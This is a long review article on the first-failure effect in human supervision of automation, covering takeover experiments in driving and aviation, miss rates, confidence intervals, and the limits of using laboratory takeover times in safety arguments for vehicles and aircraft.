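# The first-failure effect and the external validity of takeover experiments used in safety arguments

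## Human takeover and the numbers that describe it

Automated systems that fly aircraft, warn air traffic controllers of conflicts or steer cars usually depend on a person to step in when they fail or reach a limit. In a takeover, that person resumes control. People who supervise automation tend to handle the first failure they meet worse than later ones. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the first-failure effect. But most takeover experiments use participants who know a takeover is coming, go through several of them and have used the system only briefly. Engineers and regulators nevertheless rely on the resulting figures in vehicle approval, aircraft certification and formal proofs of safety.

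### From the request to stable control

A car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while the driver reads on a phone. A broken-down lorry blocks the lane ahead, a situation the system cannot handle. Seven seconds before it would hit the lorry, the car issues a takeover request with a tone and a dashboard message. The driver looks up, returns hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals, works out what is wrong, and brakes or changes lane. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, divides this process into perception, cognitive processing, choice of a response, motor readiness and action. These stages overlap, and the driver's hands can be back on the wheel before the driver has understood anything about the lorry.

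Takeover time is measured from the request to the driver's first control action. If there is no request, it is measured from the critical event, such as the moment the car begins to drift. The international standard ISO 21959 defines the end point as the start of manual driving, but in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, with hands on the wheel or a press of a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% down. The choice affects the result, because experiments that Liang and colleagues cite found that the time to physical readiness changes little from one situation to another. Anyone who measures only that will conclude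 that drivers respond much alike everywhere. Zhang and colleagues accepted a button press as a takeover. Liang and colleagues adopted the stricter definition but still quote the older average.

The time budget is the time from the request or event until the system reaches its limit or the car collides with something. In the motorway case it is seven seconds, a common value in experiments. At 120 km/h the car covers about 233 metres in that time. A driver who first brakes after 2.9 seconds has used up 97 metres and has 4.1 seconds left at the original speed. Liang and colleagues write the relation as a sum:

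time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

An experimenter can calculate the buffer afterwards by subtraction, but a designer has to set it beforehand, without knowing how long a particular driver will need. Drivers generally take longer to take over when they have more time, so a measured takeover time partly reflects how urgent the situation looked.

Takeover quality covers what happens after the driver's first action. A driver can touch the brake within two seconds and still swerve into the next lane, and may take several more seconds to regain stable control. Researchers have no agreed measure of takeover quality. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes, including lateral acceleration, lane position, workload and comfort, and warned that this variety can lead studies to opposite conclusions. In their example, one research team treated a long minimum time to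 collision (the closest the car comes to a crash, in seconds) as a sign of a good takeover, while another objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

Some drivers do not act at all before the budget runs out. These non-responses have no takeover time, so an average can leave them out. If 18 of 20 drivers act after a mean of 2.7 seconds and two never act, the mean takeover time is 2.7 seconds, even though one driver in ten has hit the lorry. For events that come without a signal, researchers often report a miss rate, the share of events that the operator fails to notice. A non-response is not always a miss, since a driver can notice a hazard and still do nothing, perhaps assuming that the car will deal with it.

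### Who has to watch the road

The level of automation determines what the driver in the example should have been doing. The usual scale, from a joint standard by the engineering association SAE International and the standards body ISO, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may look away but must take over on request. The driver, who is reading, is therefore using a Level 3 system as its designers intended, but would be misusing a Level 2 system.

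These roles describe the system's design, so the scale specifies who should be watching the road but is not evidence that anyone is. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it".

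The standard's table of roles, as reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, gives both the system and the user duties at Level 3. The system must determine when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, or when it has suffered a relevant failure, and issue "a timely request to intervene". The user must respond "in a timely manner". Neither duty has a figure in seconds, so one has to come from elsewhere, and takeover experiments are the obvious source. If the user does not respond, the standard's Level 3 sequence ends in a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in the lane, which carries its own risks on a fast motorway.

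### Requests, silent failures and unforeseen hazards

The lorry is the easiest case, because the system detected its limit and warned the driver. In a silent failure, the system gives no warning. For example, the steering assistance may lose the lane markings in low sun and let the car drift without a tone or message. The driver has to notice the drift before any of the later steps can begin. With an unforeseen hazard, every component works and the display correctly shows that the system is on, but the driver still has to act because the road ahead holds something the designers never equipped the system to detect or handle, such as a fallen ladder.

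The driver's task differs between these events. An announced request tests how fast a person can resume driving after a signal. A silent failure or an unforeseen hazard also tests whether the person was watching and recognised that something was wrong. The start time for a silent failure is also a matter of judgement. An experimenter can measure from when the steering drops out or from the car's first visible movement, and the two choices give different takeover times for the same behaviour.

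In principle, a Level 3 system announces its own limits and failures, whereas partial automation leaves the driver to catch all three kinds of event. Unannounced events can still occur under conditional automation, because the table of roles also requires the Level 3 user to notice relevant failures elsewhere in the vehicle, such as a broken suspension part, and take over without a request.

Studies often pool these events. Zhang and colleagues combined responses to takeover requests with responses to critical events on the road, and coded whether a request was present. Only 34 of their 520 average takeover times came from conditions without a request. The overall average almost entirely reflects announced requests, so it would be a mistake to apply it to silent failures. Safe-D (2021), a research programme with funding from the US Department of Transportation, ran a simulator experiment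 on silent failures because it saw a gap in the research on them.

Researchers also dispute what deserves the name "automation failure". Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people perform, and used three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow kind. They proposed a classification that adds systemic failures and breakdowns between human and automation to the plain loss of a component or function. Replies followed in the same journal:

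- Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that progress in safety needs such a classification, since people will disagree about where the system ends and who sets the standard that it failed to meet. She also worried that the label would steer blame toward the technology or the operator and away from the organisation, but saw a use for an imperfect list in testing.
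- Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, put the weight on displays, because automation that performs as designed can still end in a safety event if the crew cannot tell what it is doing.
- van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification, which borrows a well-known division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge.
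- Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to place failures within a whole system of several people and several machines.

The broad sense of "failure" is more useful for studying takeover because the driver has the same few seconds whether a sensor has died or the designers didn't anticipate a hazard such as a ladder. But the broad sense also makes it easier to treat an experiment on one kind of failure as evidence about another, so the kind has to be stated each time.

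### What "first" means

A first failure is the first time a given operator meets a failure or limit of a given automated system. The first-failure effect is a slower, poorer or missing response to that failure compared with the same operator's responses to later ones. Failures are counted separately for each pairing of operator and system, so a lane-keeping system may have failed thousands of times across a fleet and still produce a first failure for someone who bought the car last week. Similarly, a pilot with long experience of one autopilot can still have a first failure with another.

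A driver's first failure can also be an expected one. Forewarned participants, who know from the instructions, practice or earlier trials that a takeover will come, can meet their first failure with a foot already over the brake. A driver who has met one failure in three years may be nearly as surprised by the next. If an experiment gives participants two practice takeovers, the "first" takeover it reports from the main session is at least their third.

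### From an experiment to a safety argument

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, settings and times than those in the study. Unlike drivers on the road, participants in takeover experiments expect to have to take over and sit in a simulator where a crash can't hurt them. They have also used the system for only an hour, whereas an owner may have used it for a year. The experiments are still useful, but these differences limit what they can be used for.

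A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it reproduces the real value, and relative validity if it reproduces only the direction of a difference. If holding a phone delays drivers' responses by a second in the simulator but by half a second on the road, the simulator has only relative validity. That is enough for choosing between two warning sounds, but not for setting a time budget, which requires the actual number of seconds. Real values are hard to come by. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, against 2.72 seconds in the largely simulator-based studies of Zhang and colleagues, and attributed the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators. The drivers, systems and events also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the simulator. Even a simulator that reproduced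 the car and the road perfectly could give the wrong number, because the person in it is waiting for the failure.

A safety argument is a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If the system relies on a human, the argument includes a takeover assumption, which is the premise that the human resumes control within a stated time with a stated probability. An experimental result becomes this assumption in several steps. Researchers time a few dozen people and reduce the times to a summary statistic, usually a mean. An engineer turns the mean into a parameter, for example by adding a buffer to get a seven-second budget. The safety argument then includes the claim that drivers take over within seven seconds, usually without the details of the practice runs, the instructions and the number of repetitions.

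Liang and colleagues do part of this conversion. They subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that ten studies recommended, which gave an average buffer of 6.00 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. For three of the ten studies, the "typical" time was the midpoint of a range. They also warn in the same review against designing from means, because takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers at the fast end and a minority taking far longer.

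A small calculation shows how much a mean can hide. Assume that takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a standard right-skewed shape, with a mean of 2.7 seconds. If the standard deviation is 1.0 second, about two drivers in a thousand need more than seven seconds. If it is 1.8 seconds, about three in a hundred do. Both standard deviations lie within the range that Liang and colleagues tabulate from individual experiments. Non-responses come on top, so the probability that matters for a time budget *b* is

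P(takeover within *b*) = (1 − *q*) × F(*b*)

where *q* is the probability that the driver never acts and F(*b*) is the share of responding drivers who act within *b* seconds. A mean takeover time supplies neither term. Even this expression covers only the first control action, and the claim that the car avoids the lorry needs evidence about takeover quality too.

Both *q* and F also vary with the person, the event and the person's history with the system. Zhang and colleagues found that second takeovers were about one second faster than first ones, so a mean over both is too short for first takeovers and too long for second ones. Anyone using a takeover time in a safety argument needs to establish which operator it describes, what kind of failure that operator met, and how many failures the operator had met before.

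## Laboratory experiments on the first automation failure

In a laboratory, experimenters can control how many automation failures a person has experienced, which is hardly possible on a road or in an airline cockpit. The usual experiment starts with training, followed by a run in which the automation works correctly, so that participants learn to rely on it. The automation then fails once, and the experimenter records whether the participant notices, how long that takes and what the participant does next. Some experiments stop there, while others add further failures to compare the responses.

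The design needs many participants because each can experience a first failure only once. A two-hour session may yield hundreds of routine responses per participant but only one response to a first failure. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, an analysis of pilots in simulators, noted that studies of unexpected events often get only one data point per person, which is too few for firm conclusions. If 6 of 20 participants miss the failure, the observed miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of 30% would take roughly 320 participants.

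Presenting several failures to each participant yields more data, but averaging the results can hide the first-failure effect. If half the participants miss their first failure and a quarter miss each later one, the average miss rate over ten failures is 27.5%, close to the 25% rate for later failures alone. Order is also confounded with practice and fatigue, because a participant's second failure comes later in the session, when they know the task better and may be more tired. A cleaner comparison gives two groups the same time on the task but exposes only one of them to an earlier failure.

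### Long reliable runs

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people monitor automation less well when its reliability is constant. Forty participants completed four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either low or high, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently and reliability made no difference.

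The researchers called the decline complacency, meaning that people monitor automation less than its record justifies. The routine failed repeatedly, however, so most of the data concern later failures. The experiment bears on first failures only by showing how quickly people can become less vigilant with a steady system, and that this happened when they had other work to do.

A follow-up, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), reduced the number of automation failures to one. One group performed tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring together, a second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. Participants with all three tasks were worse at catching the single automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions under manual control. They also caught it more often when it occurred in the first ten minutes of the 30-minute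 session than in the last ten. The group that only monitored engines did equally well in both periods.

Growing reliance on the automation would explain the late decline in the three-task group, but so might a loss of attention over half an hour. The same decline appeared in the simple vigilance task. An experiment cannot separate the two explanations if a late failure always follows a longer session.

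The evidence is mixed on whether people detect failures worse when they monitor automation than when they do the task themselves. Gawron's (2019) review of failure-detection research, *Is Something Wrong?*, cites an experiment in which participants detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring themselves and under 40% when automation did it. It also cites a 1977 study in which 15 professional pilots, landing in a simulator with no visibility, missed failures on the axis they were flying by hand but none on an automated axis. The most plausible account, according to Gawron, is an older suggestion that controlling a system helps a person notice its failures only if the control task gives useful cues and leaves enough attention free. None of these comparisons isolates the first failure.

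### First and second failures of the same aid

In a Berlin experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) isolated the effect of a first failure by giving some participants an early failure and others none. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that 88 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, such as a blocked valve, an alarm lit up and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. If the participant confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair. Participants could check the diagnosis first by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to log a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

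The failure was a wrong diagnosis delivered in the same way as the correct ones. This made it a silent failure, although participants could check the contradicting readings in a few clicks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 22. Two groups received the critical wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and the other two received it after twenty. Within each pair, one group had already received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

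*Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes how participants were prepared. They practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours on the first day and had to pass a 45-minute test on the second. They then tried the aid, which gave only correct diagnoses during practice. The experimenters told them that its reliability was high but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before confirming it. All groups expected five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess that the last fault was near.

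Participants who followed the wrong advice at the end of the session:

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Critical failure was their first | Critical failure was their second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Despite the warning, one in five participants accepted the first wrong diagnosis, compared with about one in twenty of those who had already seen the aid fail. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.03), but only eleven people in all accepted a wrong diagnosis. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 11% to 35% for the first failure and 1% to 15% for the second, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

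Almost all of the difference between the first and second failures comes from participants who had seen five correct diagnoses. Among those who had seen twenty, three followed the wrong advice at the first failure and two at the second. What people learn from an early failure may fade, or the numbers may be too small to show anything at this level of detail. Fewer participants followed the first wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones than after five, though the researchers found no significant effect of run length.

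The participants' checking habits suggest that the effect of an early failure did not fade. In the two groups with the longer sessions, people who had met an early failure later checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, while those who had not checked 92.0%. The gap persisted through all four blocks. Participants' trust ratings, on a ten-point scale, dropped sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly as correct diagnoses accumulated. People can therefore report renewed trust in a system and still check it more carefully than before.

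Of the eleven participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings, but five had opened all of them. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had just looked at, and three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. Manzey and colleagues described this as looking but not seeing. They had found signs of it in their first experiment with 56 students, where 18 participants followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis and 11 of them had checked everything they needed to. Those who caught the error spent more time on each reading once the data contradicted the aid, whereas those who missed it kept their usual pace. A log of where people click or look can therefore make their supervision look better than it is.

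### Missing, wrong and incomplete help

People cope with some forms of first failure much better than others. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two forms in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control task with the help of a decision aid, which gave perfect advice over several trials. The aid then failed unexpectedly, giving one group no advice and the other wrong advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

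While the aid was correct, participants who had it were faster and more accurate and reported a lower workload. The failure worsened all three measures in both groups. Missing advice slowed participants and reduced their accuracy slightly, while wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. This result fits the distinction between announced and silent failures, since operators can see that advice is missing and know to make the diagnosis themselves, but wrong advice looks the same as correct advice. Earlier comparisons had not made the two errors equally unexpected. This design avoided that flaw by making each error the participant's first.

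Pilots also detect failures more readily when the aircraft moves noticeably, even if no alarm sounds. Gawron summarises a 1968 simulator study in which pilots flew final approaches and the autopilot sometimes failed. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures when the autopilot simply stopped controlling the aircraft, and 5 of 216 when it pushed the aircraft slowly off course. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect the first kind of failure and 7.2 seconds to detect the second. In a 1997 study, 24 pilots took 1 to 5 seconds to recognise or first respond to a sudden roll, but 13 to 263 seconds when the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows the aircraft's tilt, slowly drifted from the true value.

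The amount of work that people hand over to automation also matters. In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compared automation to a tree, which does more damage when it falls if it has grown taller. Automation that does more of the work helps more while it is working but also does more harm when it fails.

An experiment in simulated air traffic control complicates that rule. Its 192 participants had to keep aircraft from coming too close to one another, using one or both of two tools. One tool highlighted conflicts and near misses for the participant to resolve, and the other, more automated tool resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed once. When only the resolving tool failed, participants who also had highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had the resolving tool alone, and their miss rate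 was 8 percentage points lower. But the miss rate was 42 points higher than with the resolving tool alone when highlighting was the only tool and it failed, and 15 points higher when both tools failed together.

The likely reason is that participants let the highlighting direct their attention and so tended to overlook a conflict that was not highlighted. A modest aid can therefore produce more misses than a powerful one if people use it to decide where to look. Since each participant met only one failure, the experiment compares one kind of first failure with another. Like the comparison of missing and wrong advice, it cannot show whether participants would have handled a second failure better.

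### Surprising events in the cockpit

The largest comparison of first and later events outside driving comes from flight simulators. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies in which pilots met an unexpected event, either outside the window, such as another aircraft on the runway, or inside the cockpit, such as a warning light. The aim was to estimate how often pilots would overlook such events once NextGen, the United States programme to modernise air traffic, introduced new displays and procedures.

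The researchers borrowed two terms from the writer Nassim Taleb. A black swan is a very surprising event, which people may miss altogether. A gray swan is only somewhat surprising, and people often respond to it late. In the pooled data, the first or only unexpected event a pilot met in an experiment was a black swan, and any later ones were gray swans. They calculated the miss rate by dividing the total number of missed events across studies by the total number of events pilots experienced, so larger studies counted for more. Hooey and colleagues, who used the same method on nearly the same studies, illustrate it by combining 1 miss in 5 with 30 misses in 50 to get 31 in 55.

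| Location of the event | First or only event (black swan) | Later events (gray swan) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Inside the cockpit | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| All events | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Pilots missed 32% of events overall, though every event was clearly visible. They missed nearly half of the first events and well under a third of later ones. This difference came entirely from events outside the window. Pilots missed two in five events inside the cockpit, whether or not they had encountered one before.

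The researchers did not expect the cockpit result, and the two papers explain it differently. Hooey and colleagues proposed that pilots bring expectations from real flying. Warning lights and instrument faults are more common in service than an obstacle on the runway, so the first cockpit event in a simulator was never a complete surprise. Wickens and colleagues suspected that the studies behind the two figures differed in other ways that hid an effect. If Hooey and colleagues are right, the first failure in an experiment poorly represents a first failure in service whenever participants already know that kind of failure from their work.

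The researchers point out a problem with the 50% miss rate for first events outside the window. Many of the studies behind it used a highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the planned flight path in perspective on a cockpit screen and holds the pilot's gaze there. Pilots missed 55% of these events with the display and 33% without it, so about three quarters of the observations must have come from flights with the display to produce an average of 50%. Part of the effect that seems to come from surprise therefore comes from pilots looking down at the screen.

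Some of the effect seems to remain. Hooey and colleagues also report miss rates for all outside events, first and later combined, of 45% with the display and 22% without it. If both sets of figures come from the same flights, pilots without the display missed 33% of first events and fewer than 22% of later ones. The difference may be closer to 10 or 15 percentage points than to the 27 in the table.

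By contrast, pilots who used a head-up display, which projects flight information onto a transparent screen in their forward view, missed 37% of first events and 40% of later ones, so they showed no first-event effect. No study combined a head-up display with a highway in the sky, so the highway display cannot have distorted these figures. However, the figures combine events outside and inside the cockpit, and the head-up display made pilots more likely to miss things outside, which may have raised the miss rate for later events. Pilots without a head-up display missed 48% of first events and 28% of later ones, but this group includes all the flights with a highway in the sky.

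Three further features limit what the pooled rates can say about automation:

- Many of the events were hazards, such as a radio tower near the flight path, and not failures of any automated system. The rates measure noticing and give no takeover time, because too few studies reported response times.
- An event counted as "later" even if the earlier one involved a different system. If failures count separately for each pairing of operator and system, some gray swans were first failures too, and the comparison may understate the effect.
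- The significance tests treated every event as independent, although one pilot could contribute several later events. The researchers also accepted p < 0.1 as significant. The main contrasts were far stronger than that, but their exact p-values deserve little weight. The two papers even attach the same test statistic, 24.7, to different comparisons, though their miss rates agree.

### When the second failure is slower

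*Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* found the reverse of the first-failure effect. In the experiment, 85 participants monitored automated aircraft functions, and some faced a second failure after the first. Participants reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first, as hypothesized. The paper calls this delay cognitive lock-up.

Timing probably explains the difference. In Berlin, participants met at least five correct diagnoses between the first wrong one and the second, so they had long since finished dealing with the first. Lock-up arises when a failure occurs while the operator is still occupied with an earlier one. Gawron's review describes lock-up in 39 maritime studies students, who diagnosed disturbances in a simulated ship one at a time instead of together and took longer as a result. The measurements of ability also fit this explanation. Participants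 with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster to failures, but their advantage was small for the first failure and larger for the second, when an operator would have an unfinished problem to keep in mind.

Having experienced a failure and still being occupied with it can therefore have opposite effects on how a person handles the next one. An experiment could separate these effects by giving participants the second failure either ten seconds or ten minutes after the first. Until someone runs such an experiment, it would be unsafe to assume that a person who has just handled one failure is ready for the next. Real faults often come in clusters, because one broken component can disturb several systems at once.

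### Laboratory miss rates and real operators

Miss rates in these experiments vary widely even within one laboratory, which makes them hard to use in a safety argument as part of *q*, the probability that the operator never acts. In the Berlin group's experiments with the same simulated life-support system, the share of participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 75%. The rate depended on details of the task and training that have no exact counterpart in a control room or a car.

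The experiments differ most from real work in time on the system. Participants used the Berlin aid for half an hour to two hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years. They could not say how much this affected their results. A longer reliable run did not increase errors in their experiment, but twenty correct diagnoses are weak evidence of what happens after several thousand.

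The participants also differ from real operators, in ways that could bias the miss rate up or down. Students have less skill and less to lose than professionals, which could raise it. They also know they are being observed, and in Berlin they had explicit instructions to check every diagnosis, which could lower it. Many of the flight studies tested private pilots alone in the cockpit, and Hooey and colleagues expected that the two pilots of an airliner would miss fewer events. Researchers disagree about whether effects found with novices on simplified tasks carry over to qualified operators in realistic simulators.

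Wickens and colleagues planned to include real accident reports in their pooled data. They gave up because the pilots in nearly all the relevant reports had eventually detected the problem, and without video or eye tracking the researchers could rarely tell when. A real pilot who notices a fault after a minute counts as having detected it, whereas a simulator trial may have ended by then. It is also unknown how many faults pilots overlook on flights that end safely, since those flights don't lead to accident reports.

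The direction of the effect is more useful to a designer than its size. The evidence is strongest for failures that come after a reliable run, look like normal operation and occur away from where the operator is looking, especially if the operator has other tasks. For such a failure, a designer has good reason to expect more misses the first time than the second. The experiments do not justify using 20%, 48% or any other figure in a safety argument as the rate for pilots, controllers or drivers in service.

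## Models that explain why the first failure is handled worst

A miss rate measured in a laboratory applies to a car or a cockpit only if the same causes are present there. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people handle the first failure worst, and these lead to different predictions about the second failure and a failure after years of trouble-free use.

### Four explanations

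The simplest model is low expectancy. People who think a failure is unlikely look less often where it would show and need more evidence before accepting that it has happened. One failure raises their estimate of the risk, so they should handle a second one better, especially if it follows soon. Long failure-free use lowers the estimate again, so an owner who experienced one failure three years ago should handle the next one almost as badly as an owner who has never experienced one. A credible warning should help nearly as much as a real failure.

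Over-trust concerns the system more than the event. The operator believes the automation is more competent than it is and checks it too little, until a failure corrects the mistake. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. A well-timed takeover request should do little to correct over-trust, because the car has done what its makers promised.

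Vigilance fades over minutes and hours as a person watches a system that needs nothing from them. Gouraud and colleagues connect this with mind wandering, citing a simulator experiment in which pilots thought more about unrelated matters at higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system. If fading attention alone explained the first-failure effect, operators would handle the second failure in a session no better than the first, unless the first had roused them for a while. Their performance would depend on the length of the current drive, and years of ownership would make no difference.

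The remaining explanation is that people have never performed a takeover. They do not know what the tone means, how the system disengages or how heavy the steering will feel. This should slow them even when they expect the event and notice it at once. Practice should remove most of the problem, but a warning alone should not.

| Explanation | Second failure, minutes after the first | First failure after years of smooth use |
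|---|---|---|
| Low expectancy | Better, with a gain that fades | Very poor |
| Over-trust | Better while trust stays low | Poor, since trust is high and settled |
| Declining vigilance | No better, or briefly better | Depends on the length of the drive, not on the years |
| Unfamiliar procedure | Better, with a lasting gain | As poor as a new user's, unless the owner often takes over for other reasons |

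Another account attributes poor takeovers to impaired situation awareness, meaning that the operator has lost track of what is happening. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites this account to explain why people who resume control can be slower or less accurate than people who did the task by hand throughout. The account explains why people handle the first failure worse than later ones only if the first failure makes them keep better track afterwards.

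### An experiment to separate them

Every participant would use the automation for a long failure-free run and then meet one identical critical failure. The experimenters would change one thing per group before that failure:

- One group hears that a failure is likely on this drive, which raises expectancy.
- One group hands control back and forth at planned points, such as motorway exits, which teaches the procedure without any failure.
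- One group watches the system make a harmless error that calls for no response, which should lower trust.
- One group takes a break shortly before the failure, which should restore vigilance.
- A control group does none of these things.

The manipulations would overlap in their effects. A harmless error lowers trust but also makes people expect more errors, so only its benefit beyond that of the warning would be evidence of over-trust. Repeating the experiment with an announced failure would help separate the explanations, because an unfamiliar procedure should slow people even after a takeover request, whereas over-trust and poor vigilance should do most harm when the system fails silently.

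These experiments need many participants because each person supplies only one response. A study needs about 100 participants per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 48% to 29%, the pooled difference between first and later events among pilots. Five groups need about 500 people, and adding the announced failure doubles that. This is probably one reason the evidence is split among separate models for expectancy, trust and surprise.

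### Expectancy measured in bits

The Hick-Hyman law, which Wickens and colleagues cite as the standard account of slow responses to improbable events, comes from tasks in which people respond as fast as they can to one of several signals:

RT = a + b log₂(1/p)

RT is the response time and p is the probability of the signal that appeared. The constant a is the time taken by everything that does not depend on probability, such as moving the hand. The term log₂(1/p) measures how improbable the signal was in bits, so a probability of a half gives one bit, a quarter gives two and an eighth gives three. The slope b is the number of seconds each bit adds.

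Suppose that a simulator participant meets one event a minute and a car owner meets one per 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes. In any given second, the owner's event is 60,000 times less probable. The constant a cancels out, so the owner takes b log₂(60,000) longer to respond than the participant, and the logarithm is about 16 bits. At an assumed 0.15 seconds per bit, the extra time is 2.4 seconds, nearly as long as the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found.

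This figure is only an illustration, because the slope is assumed and doubling it doubles the result. The calculation extends the law far beyond the short lists of signals it describes, since eight equally likely signals amount to only three bits. Participants in choice experiments learn the probabilities, but an owner who believes the system never fails has in effect set p to zero, which makes the predicted response time infinite. The law also describes people who are looking at the signal and always respond to it, so it has no term for a driver who never notices.

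An explanation based only on surprise leaves out the urgency of the situation. In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) analyzed five simulator experiments in which a car ahead braked without warning. They used only the first braking event from each experiment, which was designed to surprise the driver. Average braking times still ranged from 1.04 to 3.32 seconds, depending largely on the gap to the car ahead and how hard it braked.

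The formula is also hard to reconcile with how much faster people respond to a second failure than to a first. If an owner doubles the estimated failure rate after a first failure, the second is one bit less surprising, and the formula predicts a response 0.15 seconds faster. Zhang and colleagues found that second takeovers were about one second faster than first ones, which would require a difference of almost seven bits, or a hundredfold rise in the perceived probability of failure. Such a rise is conceivable in a simulator, where participants can infer from one takeover what kind of experiment they are in. Otherwise, something besides expectancy, such as practice, must account for much of the improvement.

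### N-SEEV and the wandering eye

Explaining misses requires a different kind of model. N-SEEV (noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value) uses four steps to simulate where a pilot looks. Wickens and colleagues tested it on their pooled pilot miss rates.

1. A simulated eye moves around a cockpit layout, making two fixations (pauses on one spot) per second. Each area attracts the eye through its salience, meaning its contrast with the background, through the expectancy that something will change there, and through the value of seeing that change. Effort, which grows with the distance the eye must travel, works against a move. The model adds these four influences with adjustable weights.
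2. An event appears, such as a grey circle outside the window. It has its own salience, expectancy and value.
3. The model records how long the eye takes to land on the event. If it has not done so within 7.5 seconds, or about 15 fixations, the event counts as missed.
4. Since the eye may be near the event or far from it at the start, the researchers repeat the simulation 1,000 times. The share of runs over the limit is the predicted miss rate.

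Wickens and colleagues set expectancy to 0 for first events and 0.2 for later ones. A pilot can still look at an event with zero expectancy because it is salient or valuable, or because it lies in the path of a routine scan. Wickens and colleagues also varied whether the event occurred inside or outside the cockpit and whether the pilot had a highway-in-the-sky display. They represented the display by raising the expectancy and value of the main flight instrument.

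Across the six conditions from these three contrasts, predicted and observed miss rates correlated at r = 0.73. All six predictions fell within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four fell within 7. But with only six points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. The test was also not fully independent. Wickens and colleagues took the 7.5-second limit from an earlier experiment on noticing changes in a cockpit display, but write that they had no firm basis for it beyond its fit to that experiment and to the pooled pilot data.

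The model underestimated the effect of expectancy. The observed difference between first and later events was 2.7 times the predicted difference, so a gap of 27 points in the data corresponds to a gap of about 10 in the simulation. Wickens and colleagues suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because the pilot may not realise that a failure is possible until one happens. They also note that people may treat very small probabilities non-linearly, so that the step from 0.2 to 0 matters more than its size implies.

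Their other explanation is that the highway display inflated the miss rate for first events. Without the display, the observed gap may be closer to 10 or 15 points, which is close to what the model predicts. The misfit is therefore weak evidence that first failures are special.

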